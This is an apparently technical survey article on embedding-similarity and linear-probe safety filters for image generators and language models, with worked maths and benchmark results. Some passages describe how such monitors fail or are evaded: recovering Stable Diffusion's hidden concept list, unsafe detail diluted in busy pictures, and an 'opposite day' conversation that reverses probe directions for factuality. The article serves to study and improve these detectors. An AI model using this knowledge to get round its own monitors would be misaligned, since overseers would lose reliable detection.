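# Embedding similarity as a detector of forbidden concepts in AI systems

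## Detecting a concept by its position in a vector space

An embedding-similarity detector is a safety filter that uses a neural network to turn an input into a list of numbers. It compares that list with another that represents something forbidden, such as nudity or a request for a cyberattack, and flags the input if the two are close enough. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter of this kind in 2022, and researchers now build similar detectors on the internal states of language models. The comparison takes only some multiplication and addition once the network has computed its numbers, but it is much less clear what closeness shows about the input.

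### Embeddings and activations

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes to represent a whole text, image or other input. The list has the same number of entries whether the input is one word or ten pages. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical current design, an open model from Google. The model splits the input into tokens (for text, words or pieces of words), and a transformer, the standard neural network for language, computes a vector for each token that also depends on all the other tokens. The model then averages these vectors, maps the average to 768 numbers, and scales the result to length 1. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger Google model that produces 3,072 numbers per input. Both models place text, images, audio and video in one space, so the vector for a sentence can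 be compared directly with the vector for a photograph.

An activation is a vector that a model computes on the way to its output. A language model computes one for each token at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The model uses these numbers to predict the next token, and they were not designed for comparison. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tests detectors of harmful requests, averaging the activations of each prompt's last eight tokens into one vector.

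Embedding models put related inputs near each other because their training penalises them for doing otherwise. In contrastive training, each example pairs a query with a related target, and unrelated items serve as negatives. Write s⁺ for the similarity of the query to its target, s⁻ for its similarity to a negative, and τ for a constant that sets how sharply differences count. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is then

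loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ) ) ]

With one negative and τ = 0.1, a model that gives both the positive and the negative a similarity of 0.8 has a loss of 0.69. If the negative's similarity drops to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.13. Training on billions of tokens of such examples moves the embeddings of related inputs closer together and those of unrelated inputs farther apart.

Texts count as "related" here if the developers paired them for training. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual pairs as web page titles with their text, posts with comments, questions with answers, and texts that share a label. A few datasets concern toxicity, but most of the pairs have nothing to do with whether a text is permitted. A question about making a poison may be close to a question about treating poisoning,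 which is correct by the standards of this training.

Language models have no such loss, and the reason for expecting order among their activations is less direct. At the last layer, a model scores each possible next word by the dot product (defined below) of a vector for the context with a vector for the word. Two contexts that call for the same continuations therefore need similar products with every word vector, which pulls the two context vectors together. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, in a simplified mathematical model of language, that learning next-word probabilities leads a model to represent underlying concepts as directions. An important limit for detectors is that results of this kind cover only the last layer, while experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers (Lee, Canby and colleagues, *A Survey on the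 Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). Why this happens is an open problem.

### Three measures of closeness

For two vectors a and b with n numbers each, the common measures are these:

- Dot product: a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ
- Cosine similarity: cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where θ is the angle between the vectors and |a| = √(a₁² + … + aₙ²) is the length of a
- Euclidean distance: |a − b| = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

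The dot product grows with the length of the vectors. Cosine similarity ignores length. Take a concept vector c = (1, 0, 0) and compare three inputs with it:

| Input | Length | Dot product with c | Cosine with c | Distance from c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 4.47 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.89 |

The dot product scores (3, 4, 0) well above (1, 0, 0), even though (1, 0, 0) is the concept vector itself, and cosine similarity reverses the order. A detector that flags dot products above 2 therefore catches only the first input, while one that flags cosines above 0.8 catches only the second. The third row is the first input scaled down to length 1, and its dot product and cosine are equal.

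As Google notes in its course material on similarity measures, all three measures give the same ranking for any vectors of length 1, because their dot product equals their cosine and their distance is √(2 − 2 cos θ). The choice of measure therefore hardly matters for the output of EmbeddingGemma 2, but it does matter for activations, which vary in length. Length can carry information of its own, some of it unwanted. Google also warns there that items which occur often in the training data, such as popular videos, tend to get long vectors, so a dot product favours them. A filter that uses the dot product has a similar problem. The input (3, 4, 0) points more along the second axis than along c, yet it scores three times as high as a perfect match.

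### Where the concept vector comes from

The easiest way to get a concept vector is to describe the concept in words and embed the description. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) found 17 such vectors in that filter, each with its own threshold. Text embeddings can be used to detect images here because CLIP, the OpenAI model behind the filter, learned to place images near their captions. This method requires no forbidden images, but it assumes that the description's embedding is close to those of the images it is meant to detect.

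A developer who has examples can instead average the forbidden inputs and score a new input by its closeness to that average. More often, researchers subtract the average of permitted inputs, which leaves a direction from the permitted group to the forbidden one. The subtraction removes what the two groups share. Suppose the forbidden examples average (5, 2, 0) and the permitted ones (5, 0, 0). The two averages look almost alike, with a cosine of 0.93, because both have the same large first number. Their difference, (0, 2, 0), keeps only what separates them. Large shared components are common in practice. Schechter Vera and colleagues cite several studies that found embeddings crowded into narrow cones, a condition called anisotropy, and they add a term to their training loss to spread the vectors out.

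The remaining option is to train a classifier. A linear probe learns a weight vector w and an offset b from labelled activations, and scores an activation x as w · x + b. This is again a dot product with a concept vector, but an algorithm chooses the vector to separate the two classes as well as it can. Only movement along w changes the score. According to Tsatsos, a few hundred labelled examples are enough. The drawback is that the algorithm will use anything that separates the classes in those examples. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out that if the French texts in a training set are mostly about men, a probe for French may partly be a probe for men.

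### From a score to an alarm

The detector flags an input when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of permitted inputs that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of forbidden inputs that it misses. Suppose four permitted inputs score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30, and four forbidden ones score 0.20, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. At a threshold of 0.25, both rates are 25%. At 0.18, the detector catches every forbidden input but still flags one permitted input. At 0.32, it flags no permitted inputs but misses one forbidden input.

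Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), a single number that needs no threshold. Google's *Classification* defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here a forbidden input, ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. In the toy example there are 16 such pairs, and the forbidden input scores higher in 15 of them, so the AUC is 0.94. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

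The AUC measures only how well a detector ranks inputs, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but doesn't reliably show how one will perform at a given threshold. If 0.3 were added to all eight scores, the AUC would still be 0.94, but a threshold left at 0.25 would flag every permitted input. Even without such a shift, the same AUC can correspond to very different results, depending on the threshold. On an illustrative curve with an AUC of 0.84, Google marks one threshold that catches 75% of positives with a 25% false alarm rate, and another that catches 95% with a 40% false alarm rate.

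### Five premises

The case for relying on such a detector comes down to five premises:

1. The forbidden concept has a stable location or direction in the vector space.
2. The similarity measure reflects meaning, so that a higher score means more of the concept.
3. What lies near the concept vector is the forbidden concept, and not something correlated with it.
4. A threshold set on test data holds in use.
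5. The result survives people who try to avoid detection.

Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the safe requests deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). The probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, which suggests that they responded to more than vocabulary. On a second set of prompts, the margin shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. The activations therefore contained a usable direction, but it partly reflected how harmful a prompt sounded.

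### The linear representation hypothesis

The main support for the premise of a stable direction is the linear representation hypothesis. In its plain form, as Park and colleagues state it, the hypothesis holds that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its vector space. Such concepts include whether a text is in French or English and whether the person in it is male or female. Park and colleagues distinguish three readings. In the first, a concept is a direction that all relevant pairs share, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". In the second, which is the one a detector needs, a concept is something a linear probe can measure. In the third, it is something one can change in the output by adding a vector to the model's internal state.

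Park and colleagues tested the shared-direction reading on LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, with 27 concepts. For each concept they took pairs of words that differ only in that concept, subtracted one word's vector from the other's, and checked whether the difference lined up with the average of the remaining pairs. For 26 concepts, it lined up much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part. This is good evidence for the kinds of concepts tested, mostly grammar, translation and simple word relations. A concept like "a request for help with a cyberattack" is different because it has no obvious partner word to subtract. Lee and colleagues list studies closer to safety, which found linear directions for deception, refusal and security vulnerabilities in code.

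In the same work, Park and colleagues show that next-word training does not determine which angles between activations are meaningful, which is a problem for anyone who wants to compare activations by cosine similarity. For example, the context vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first number of every context vector by 3 and divide the first number of every word vector by 3, every dot product of a context vector with a word vector stays the same, so the model makes exactly the same predictions. But the two context vectors are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Embedding models avoid this particular problem because their training loss includes cosine similarity. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) draw a broader conclusion in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They treat the hypothesis as a family of different claims, none of which provides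 a geometry of similarity, and observe that researchers still use cosines to support those claims.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly divided the question of whether the hypothesis is true into narrower questions. In its strong version, models represent every feature as a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a version of this almost certainly false, but accepts that directions approximate some concepts well. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that moving along such curves changes a model's output smoothly, so the shapes are not just a by-product of plotting. However, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that ordered circles can emerge when a network compresses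 features that are themselves linear, in which case they need not be evidence against the hypothesis.

This dispute matters less for a detector than it might seem. If the seven days sit on a circle, a vector pointing at Wednesday has a cosine of 1 with Wednesday and about 0.62 with its neighbours, so a threshold between those values picks out Wednesday. Categories made of scattered pieces are a bigger problem. For example, no straight line separates Monday and Thursday from the other five days. A forbidden category that combines several unrelated kinds of request could be scattered in the same way, and then no single concept vector would be enough to detect it.

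The weak version, that models represent some features as directions, has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, since any counterexample can be counted among the features that aren't represented that way. Lee and colleagues propose replacing it with claims that name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. Their best illustration is a small network that learned the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99%. The activations contained the information, but the researchers had first looked for it using the wrong categories. Someone who writes a policy category and then looks for its direction takes the same risk. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws a related theoretical distinction between storing features linearly and being able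 to read them out linearly.

A developer needs the hypothesis to hold for only one forbidden concept in one model, but it has to hold across the contexts in which the model will run. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that it will. Working mainly with Gemma 3, an open model from Google, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. After a few exchanges in which the user declared it "opposite day", the false answers scored as more factual than the true ones, and a direction for ethics flipped in the same way. They then refitted the factuality direction with opposite-day prompts in the training data, which prevented that reversal, and replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. The new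 direction still worked for basic science questions but reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation, so a developer who checked it only on the science questions would have missed the failure. The effect was much weaker when the context was an openly labelled science-fiction story, and the study did not test directions for forbidden requests.

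## Image filters that compare pictures with concept embeddings

Most image filters of this kind use CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP's training explains why a word can be used to detect pictures of what it names, and why the resulting scores are awkward to use.

### How CLIP matches pictures with captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query, which prevented common subjects from dominating the dataset.

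CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same size, scaled to length 1. At every training step, the encoders embed 32,768 images and their captions, and the model computes the cosine similarity between every image and every caption. A contrastive loss trains CLIP to match each image to its caption and each caption to its image, using the more than one billion wrong pairings as negatives. Because CLIP only has to pick the right caption from the batch, it can do well while neglecting negation or word order.

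CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with that of a short description of each class and picking the description with the highest cosine similarity. Radford and colleagues point out that the text encoder is then generating the weights of a linear classifier. A linear probe would have to learn such weights from labelled pictures. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

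On most datasets, a linear classifier trained on labelled pictures was 10 to 25 percentage points more accurate than descriptions alone. On average, descriptions did about as well as a classifier trained on four examples of each class. Accuracy also depends on the wording, because single words are ambiguous (a "boxer" may be a dog or an athlete) and captions in the training data were rarely one word long. Putting the class name into the phrase "A photo of a ..." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the vectors of 80 such phrases added another 3.5.

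A more serious problem for filters is that CLIP's loss depends only on differences between cosines. CLIP multiplies the cosines by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, before turning them into probabilities. At that cap, a caption with a cosine of 0.25 is favored over one with a cosine of 0.20 by odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1. The odds would be the same for 0.75 and 0.70. The loss therefore doesn't require a match to have any particular cosine, and in practice even good matches score low because images and texts occupy different regions of the space. This doesn't matter when choosing the best of several descriptions, but a filter that compares a single cosine with a fixed threshold needs a basis other than the loss for setting that threshold.

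### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion's checker does compare cosines with fixed numbers. In the code that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, distributes, the check runs on finished pictures. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a vector, which has 768 entries in this version of CLIP. The checker then computes its cosine with 20 stored text vectors. Of these, 17 stand for forbidden concepts and three for "special care" concepts, and each has its own threshold. The rule is short:

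```
x = CLIP embedding of the finished picture
margin = 0

for each special-care concept s:
    if cos(x, s) - threshold[s] + margin > 0:
        margin = 0.01

for each forbidden concept c:
    if cos(x, c) - threshold[c] + margin > 0:
        flag the picture
```

The user gets a black image in place of a flagged picture. A match with a special-care concept doesn't block a picture by itself, but it lowers the thresholds for all 17 forbidden concepts by 0.01. Suppose a picture has a cosine of 0.185 with a forbidden concept whose threshold is 0.19. Normally it passes. If it also scores 0.21 on a special-care concept with a threshold of 0.20, the forbidden concept's threshold drops to 0.18 and the checker flags the picture. The 17 thresholds all lie between 0.18 and 0.22, so a shift of 0.01 is a quarter of that range. A match with any one forbidden concept is enough to flag a picture, so every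 concept on the list adds its own false positives.

The documentation does not explain where the thresholds came from. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a text for the generator's model card, calls them "hand-engineered" and describes the concepts as "intentionally hidden" to make reverse engineering less likely. The checker's own card, *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* from CompVis, the research group that shared the model, has only "More information needed" under training data, evaluation and results. Developers who built the checker into products in 2022 had no published error rate for it.

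### What the hidden list contained

The list was published only as vectors, but Rando and colleagues soon recovered most of it. They embedded words from public lists with the same version of CLIP, compared the results with the stored vectors, and found exact matches for 15 of the 17 forbidden concepts and two of the three special-care ones. A plain list later confirmed the matches and supplied the remaining concepts; it was in a repository not mentioned in the checker's documentation. Most of the concepts were bare words, which Radford and colleagues had found to work less well than phrases as descriptions.

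Rando and colleagues could not exactly match one of the filter's stored concepts. Their best guess referred to a naked person and had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the stored vector, but the real entry referred to a naked child. The two concepts are separated by only a small angle in CLIP's space, although few distinctions matter more to a content policy.

All 17 concepts were sexual, so the checker had no vector for violence or gore, and Rando and colleagues found that violent pictures passed freely. The special-care concepts all described children, but they only lowered the thresholds for sexual content, so they did not stop violent pictures of children. The gap was in the list of concepts, so a better similarity measure would not have fixed it.

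The checker's false positives came from the embedding space itself. Rando and colleagues generated harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they substituted Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". Fifteen pictures are too few for a precise rate (the 95% interval runs from about 27% to 79%), but the swimsuit is unlikely to explain the contrast. All the blocked pictures they show exceeded the threshold for "nsfw" ("not safe for work"), and some were also close to "uncensored" and "18+". People attach these labels to web pages, and the labels don't describe any particular visual feature, so their embeddings can reflect whatever tends to appear near them online.

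*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) offers some support for this explanation. It finds that the embeddings of some celebrities' names lie close to those of sexual words in OpenAI's CLIP. The effect was much weaker in a similar model trained on one public dataset but stronger again in models trained on another, which suggests that the training data is largely responsible. The third of the five premises fails here, because what lay near the concept vector was partly a correlate of the concept.

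*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which tests a method for steering the generator away from inappropriate pictures, rejects the checker for measurement because of its "high false positive rate", but still considers it suitable for warning users and withholding pictures that may be inappropriate. That seems fair, since a user whose picture is needlessly blacked out is only annoyed and has to try again, while a biased measurement can spoil a whole experiment.

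### Why a small part of a picture is hard to detect

CLIP produces one vector for the whole picture. As a simplification, suppose this vector is the sum of one vector for each thing in the picture, scaled to length 1, and that the vectors being summed are equally long and at right angles to each other. A picture of only the forbidden thing then has a cosine of 1 with the concept embedding. With one other thing in the picture the cosine is 0.71, with three others it is 0.5, and with eight others it is 0.33. A filter with a threshold of 0.6 flags the first two pictures and misses the last two, although the forbidden part is the same in all four.

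Rando and colleagues observed the same effect in real embeddings, though these are not exact sums. Pictures with many details, only some of them sexual, often passed the filter because their embeddings were far from the concept vectors. A single part of a picture can break a rule against nudity, but the embedding behaves more like an average over all the parts.

Rando and colleagues suggest dividing the picture into segments and checking each one, or fine-tuning CLIP to give explicit content more weight. Checking segments would match the policy more closely, but it would require more computation and create more chances for a false alarm in every picture.

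### Classifiers trained on CLIP embeddings

Another way to use CLIP is to keep its embeddings and learn the concept vector from examples. A few months before Stable Diffusion appeared, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built a classifier of this type called Q16. They wanted to find offensive pictures in large datasets. Instead of choosing a word, they had an algorithm adjust two text vectors, p and n, so that morally positive pictures lay closer to p and negative ones closer to n. For vectors of length 1, a picture x counts as negative if

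x · n − x · p = x · (n − p) > 0

Q16 is a linear classifier with the weight vector n − p. Anything that raises the image's cosines with n and p equally cancels out, so Q16, unlike the Stable Diffusion checker, does not depend on the absolute level of CLIP's cosines.

Schramowski and colleagues trained and tested Q16 on photographs that volunteers had rated for moral content. It reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 78% to 85% for image networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Part of the gain came from a different network design, but a CLIP version with the same design as the ImageNet baselines still reached 90.6%, so CLIP's training on captions evidently helped. The test was easy, though, because it used only the 962 pictures rated clearly negative and the 712 rated clearly positive, leaving out the ones in between that a filter in use also has to handle.

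LAION, an organisation that publishes large datasets of captioned web images, trained a small neural network on CLIP embeddings to tag sexual pictures. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), the team gathered training pictures by searching for images whose CLIP embeddings were close to those of keywords for five categories, including "neutral", "drawing" and "porn". This takes little effort, but if CLIP places a harmless picture near a sexual keyword, that picture can enter the training set under the wrong category.

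*Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) reports that the detector was 96.1% accurate on LAION's own test of 3,000 hand-labelled images. The detector outputs a score between 0 and 1, and its users have not settled on one threshold. *Into the LAIONs Den* uses a suggested value of 0.5, while *SafeVision* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, uses 0.8.

Figures like 96.1% are a poor guide to how many of a filter's flags will be correct. An earlier LAION detector, which did not use CLIP, caught 96.45% of sexual pictures in LAION's test and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the others. *DiffusionDB* (2022) tested it on 5,000 hand-labelled pictures from Stable Diffusion. It caught 97.2% of the sexual ones, but only 31.5% of the pictures it flagged were sexual. This could have happened without the detector getting any worse, because the error rates from LAION's test would give the same 31.5% if about 4% of the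 pictures were sexual.

### How the classifiers compare

The tests so far used different pictures and definitions. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran five conventional classifiers and three vision-language models, which take a picture and written instructions, on the same images. They collected about 10,000 pictures, half from the web and half AI-generated, and labelled them by hand using 11 categories from an OpenAI content policy.

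Their measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier flags). It is their harmonic mean, so a classifier needs both to score well. Selected results follow, with a dash where a classifier does not cover the category:

| Classifier | Method | Sexual | Violence | Shocking | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
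| Stable Diffusion checker | Cosine with concept vectors | 0.785 | – | – | – |
| LAION detector | Small network on CLIP embeddings | 0.738 | – | – | – |
| MultiHeaded | Linear probes on CLIP embeddings | 0.757 | 0.426 | 0.749 | 0.292 |
| Q16 | Learned text vectors in CLIP's space | – | 0.648 | 0.784 | 0.533 |
| NudeNet | Image network without CLIP | 0.624 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4V | Vision-language model | 0.847 | 0.738 | 0.839 | 0.423 |

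The Stable Diffusion checker performs better than its reputation suggests. On sexual pictures, it used hand-set thresholds but scored higher than both classifiers trained on CLIP embeddings, and only 0.06 below GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model from 2023. However, it scored 0.833 on web pictures and only 0.727 on AI-generated ones, the kind it was meant to screen. MultiHeaded, trained only on AI-generated pictures, did the reverse, scoring 0.692 on web pictures and 0.815 on generated ones. The type of picture used to develop a filter seems to have mattered at least as much as the method.

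Q16's F1 score ranged from 0.475 to 0.784, depending on the category, much lower than the 0.97 it scored on its original test. The labels probably explain some of the gap. The annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and no classifier can fully match labels on which people differ.

Even the best model had trouble with hateful pictures. GPT-4V missed 14% of them and flagged 43% of the safe pictures in that category, while Q16 missed 31% and flagged 17%. Both overlooked some neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols. Symbols may be harder to detect by general visual resemblance because they can fill only a small part of a picture and their meaning can depend on convention.

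Qu and colleagues also looked into why generated pictures were harder for the classifiers. Many of these pictures imitate paintings or combine several small images in a grid. The team took 17 unsafe photographs that the classifiers had recognised and made versions of them in both forms. NudeNet, the LAION detector and Q16 generally recognised fewer of them as the style became more pronounced or the grid finer. This fits the explanation that small parts of a picture leave a weak signal, but the weakness isn't limited to CLIP, because NudeNet doesn't use it.

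GPT-4V was slow and expensive in this test, at about 50 minutes and $20 per 1,000 pictures. Its overall score ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on how the instructions were worded. Vision-language models have improved a great deal since then, so the comparison probably understates their current lead.

### Checking the prompt

A service can also check the prompt, which avoids generating pictures it would then discard. Lists of forbidden words are easy to edit but miss rephrasings, while trained text classifiers handle rephrasings but need retraining when the policy changes. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter meant to combine the advantages of both. It compares the prompt with each concept on an editable list by cosine similarity.

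Ordinary text embeddings are poor at detecting a forbidden concept in a prompt because the prompt's other words also influence its vector. Latent Guard adds a small trained layer on top of the image generator's text encoder. For each concept on the list, this layer computes a separate embedding of the prompt, giving more weight to words related to that concept. When the concept is "murder", the word "murdered" counts for more than the rest of "a man gets murdered". The filter blocks the prompt if its embedding for any concept is close enough to that concept's vector. This directly addresses the averaging problem, at least for text.

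To train the layer, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts containing forbidden concepts and a harmless version of each, such as "a man gets kissed". Training moves the unsafe prompt's embedding towards the concept's and the harmless prompt's embedding away from it, so the layer cannot succeed by reacting to what the two prompts share, such as the man. The full dataset contains 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts. The team kept 145 concepts out of training because operators can add concepts to the list that the layer has never seen. A prompt filter cannot detect an unsafe picture that comes from a harmless prompt.

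### Changing the embedding space

Another approach is to alter CLIP so that it no longer represents the forbidden content. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) built 165,000 sets, each containing a safe picture, its caption, and an unsafe version of both. They then fine-tuned CLIP to move the embeddings of unsafe items to those of their safe counterparts while keeping the safe embeddings where they were. An image generator that uses the new text encoder should respond to an unsafe prompt as if the unsafe part were missing.

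Safe-CLIP reduced the share of unsafe pictures Stable Diffusion produced from 35.7% to 22.2% on I2P, a collection of prompts from real users, and from 26.2% to 3.6% on prompts made in the same way as its own training data. The I2P result is the better guide to practice. In a search test with sexual queries, an unsafe picture came first 57.1% of the time with the original CLIP and 8.4% with Safe-CLIP. Poppi and colleagues counted unsafe generations with Q16 and NudeNet, which together reached an F1 score of only 0.665 in UnsafeBench, so the exact percentages for generated pictures deserve some caution.

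Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, found that Safe-CLIP's gain in safety came with a drop in average accuracy at classifying ordinary pictures from descriptions, from 74.3% for the original CLIP to 52.2%. They attribute the drop to Safe-CLIP's fixed pairs of unsafe and safe captions. In one pair, a caption about a gun on a table next to a child was matched with one about a cake on a table next to fruit. Training on such pairs moves the unsafe caption's embedding further than necessary and distorts the space around it. Yousaf and colleagues instead move each unsafe item to the nearest safe caption, which raised accuracy to 60.2% with similar safety.

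That is still 14 points below the original CLIP. Removing the unsafe content also damaged the representation of ordinary things, which casts some doubt on the premise that a concept has its own location. Safe-CLIP would also make a poor detector, since its training moves the embeddings of unsafe pictures towards those of safe ones. A service that wanted both Safe-CLIP and a filter would have to keep the original encoder for the filter.

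### Comparing a prompt with sets of examples

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) returns to detection but replaces the single concept vector with stored embeddings of many labelled prompts, some harmful and some benign. A small trained network first maps CLIP's text embeddings into a space that separates the two groups better. For a new prompt, the system finds the nearest neighbours in each group and combines their cosine similarities into one number per group. A second small network turns the two numbers into a safety score.

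In an invented example, a conventional filter flags any prompt whose cosine with a forbidden concept exceeds 0.75. It misses a disguised request at 0.70 and blocks a harmless medical question at 0.78. If the disguised request averages 0.50 with the benign neighbours and the medical question averages 0.90, comparing the two groups correctly blocks the request and allows the question. Like Q16, this method determines which of two alternatives is closer, but each alternative can consist of many scattered examples. It can therefore handle a category made of several unrelated kinds of request, as long as the stored prompts include each kind.

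When the score indicates a harmful prompt, the system still generates a picture. It then disturbs one patch of the picture's internal representation at a time and measures how much the picture's similarity to the harmful neighbours drops. It blurs the patches that cause the largest drops and leaves the rest visible to the user. Zhang and colleagues prefer this to a black image partly because a plain refusal shows an attacker where the boundary lies.

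On four sets of sexual prompts, the system removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet counted in unfiltered pictures. The old Stable Diffusion checker removed 71.2% to 74.7%, and Safe-CLIP removed 34.3% to 48.2%. SafeGen, which changes the image generator and does not examine the prompt, removed 92.7% to 99.4%, between 0.3 and 4 points less than the system. These figures measure the whole system, including the blurring, so they do not show how much the comparison with sets contributes. They also do not count harmless pictures that the system blurs by mistake. The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022.

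### What image services use

Companies disclose little about their filters. In 2024, Liu and colleagues inferred that Midjourney and Leonardo.ai appeared to use lists of forbidden words to block prompts, while OpenAI's DALL·E 3 combined word lists, a language model that processed the prompt, and a classifier for the finished picture. According to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker*, the company's software for SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, no longer includes the original CLIP checker by default, though users can add it.

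Recent research has turned to vision-language models that apply a written policy. *SafeVision* presents one with 2 or 8 billion parameters that also explains its decisions, and compares it with nine older classifiers, including the LAION detector and a commercial service from Microsoft. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) and *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) provide benchmarks for filters that must adapt to different policies. Concepts can be added to or removed from a list of vectors, but there is no obvious way for the list to express a rule such as "no nudity, except in medical illustrations". *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tests reasoning about such rules by breaking the published policies of online platforms into individual rules, recording how they affect each other, and checking whether a model can apply them to combinations of picture and text.

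## Linear probes on language model activations

A language model computes activations for every token anyway, so a detector that reads them adds very little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) reports that a probe on Llama-3.3-70B takes about 16,000 operations per token, while a separate monitoring model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 billion.

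A developer builds a probe by computing its weights from labelled examples and then combining the scores of many tokens into one verdict. How the developer does each step affects the probe's accuracy. In Google's tests on its Gemini model, two probes had weights learned in the same way, but one missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long inputs and the other missed 2%, because they combined the token scores differently.

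### The difference of class means

Call the average activation of the forbidden examples μ₊ and that of the permitted ones μ₋. A simple rule is to flag an activation x if it lies closer to μ₊ than to μ₋:

|x − μ₋|² − |x − μ₊|² > 0

Both squares contain |x|², which cancels. Dividing the rest by 2 leaves

w · x + b > 0, where w = μ₊ − μ₋ and b = −w · (μ₊ + μ₋)/2

Comparing an activation's distances to two class averages is equivalent to taking its dot product with the difference between the averages and adding an offset that puts the boundary halfway between them. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used probes with this difference as their direction to tell true statements from false ones.

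The subtraction works best if the two groups differ only in the concept. To train a deception probe, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built pairs of transcripts from 306 true facts. The system prompt (the developer's instructions) describes the assistant as honest in one version and deceptive in the other. The assistant's words are identical in both, so much of what the particular fact contributes to the activations cancels out. Bajwa and Poesio read activations only at the assistant's words, because the system prompt contains the label itself.

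### Logistic regression

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability that the input is forbidden:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

It chooses w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible. With y = 1 for forbidden examples and y = 0 for permitted ones, it minimises

loss = −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

No general formula gives the solution directly, but the derivatives are zero at the minimum, so

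Σ (p − y) = 0 and Σ (p − y) x = 0

The factor p − y is the error on one example, and it determines how much that example influences the weights. A forbidden example with p = 0.5 has 50 times the influence of one with p = 0.99, whereas the difference of means gives every example in a class the same influence. If training starts with all weights at zero and the classes are equally large, every p is 0.5 and the first step is along μ₊ − μ₋. Later steps turn the weight vector towards whatever separates the borderline cases.

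There is one case in which we can say where it ends up. Suppose the activations in each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix C, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

−½ (x − μ₊)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ₊) + ½ (x − μ₋)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ₋)

The quadratic terms cancel again, and the part that still depends on x is its dot product with

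w = C⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

*The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (Owen and Roediger, 2014) gives this as the logistic regression solution for such data. If the numbers vary independently, each number's weight is the difference between its two averages divided by its variance.

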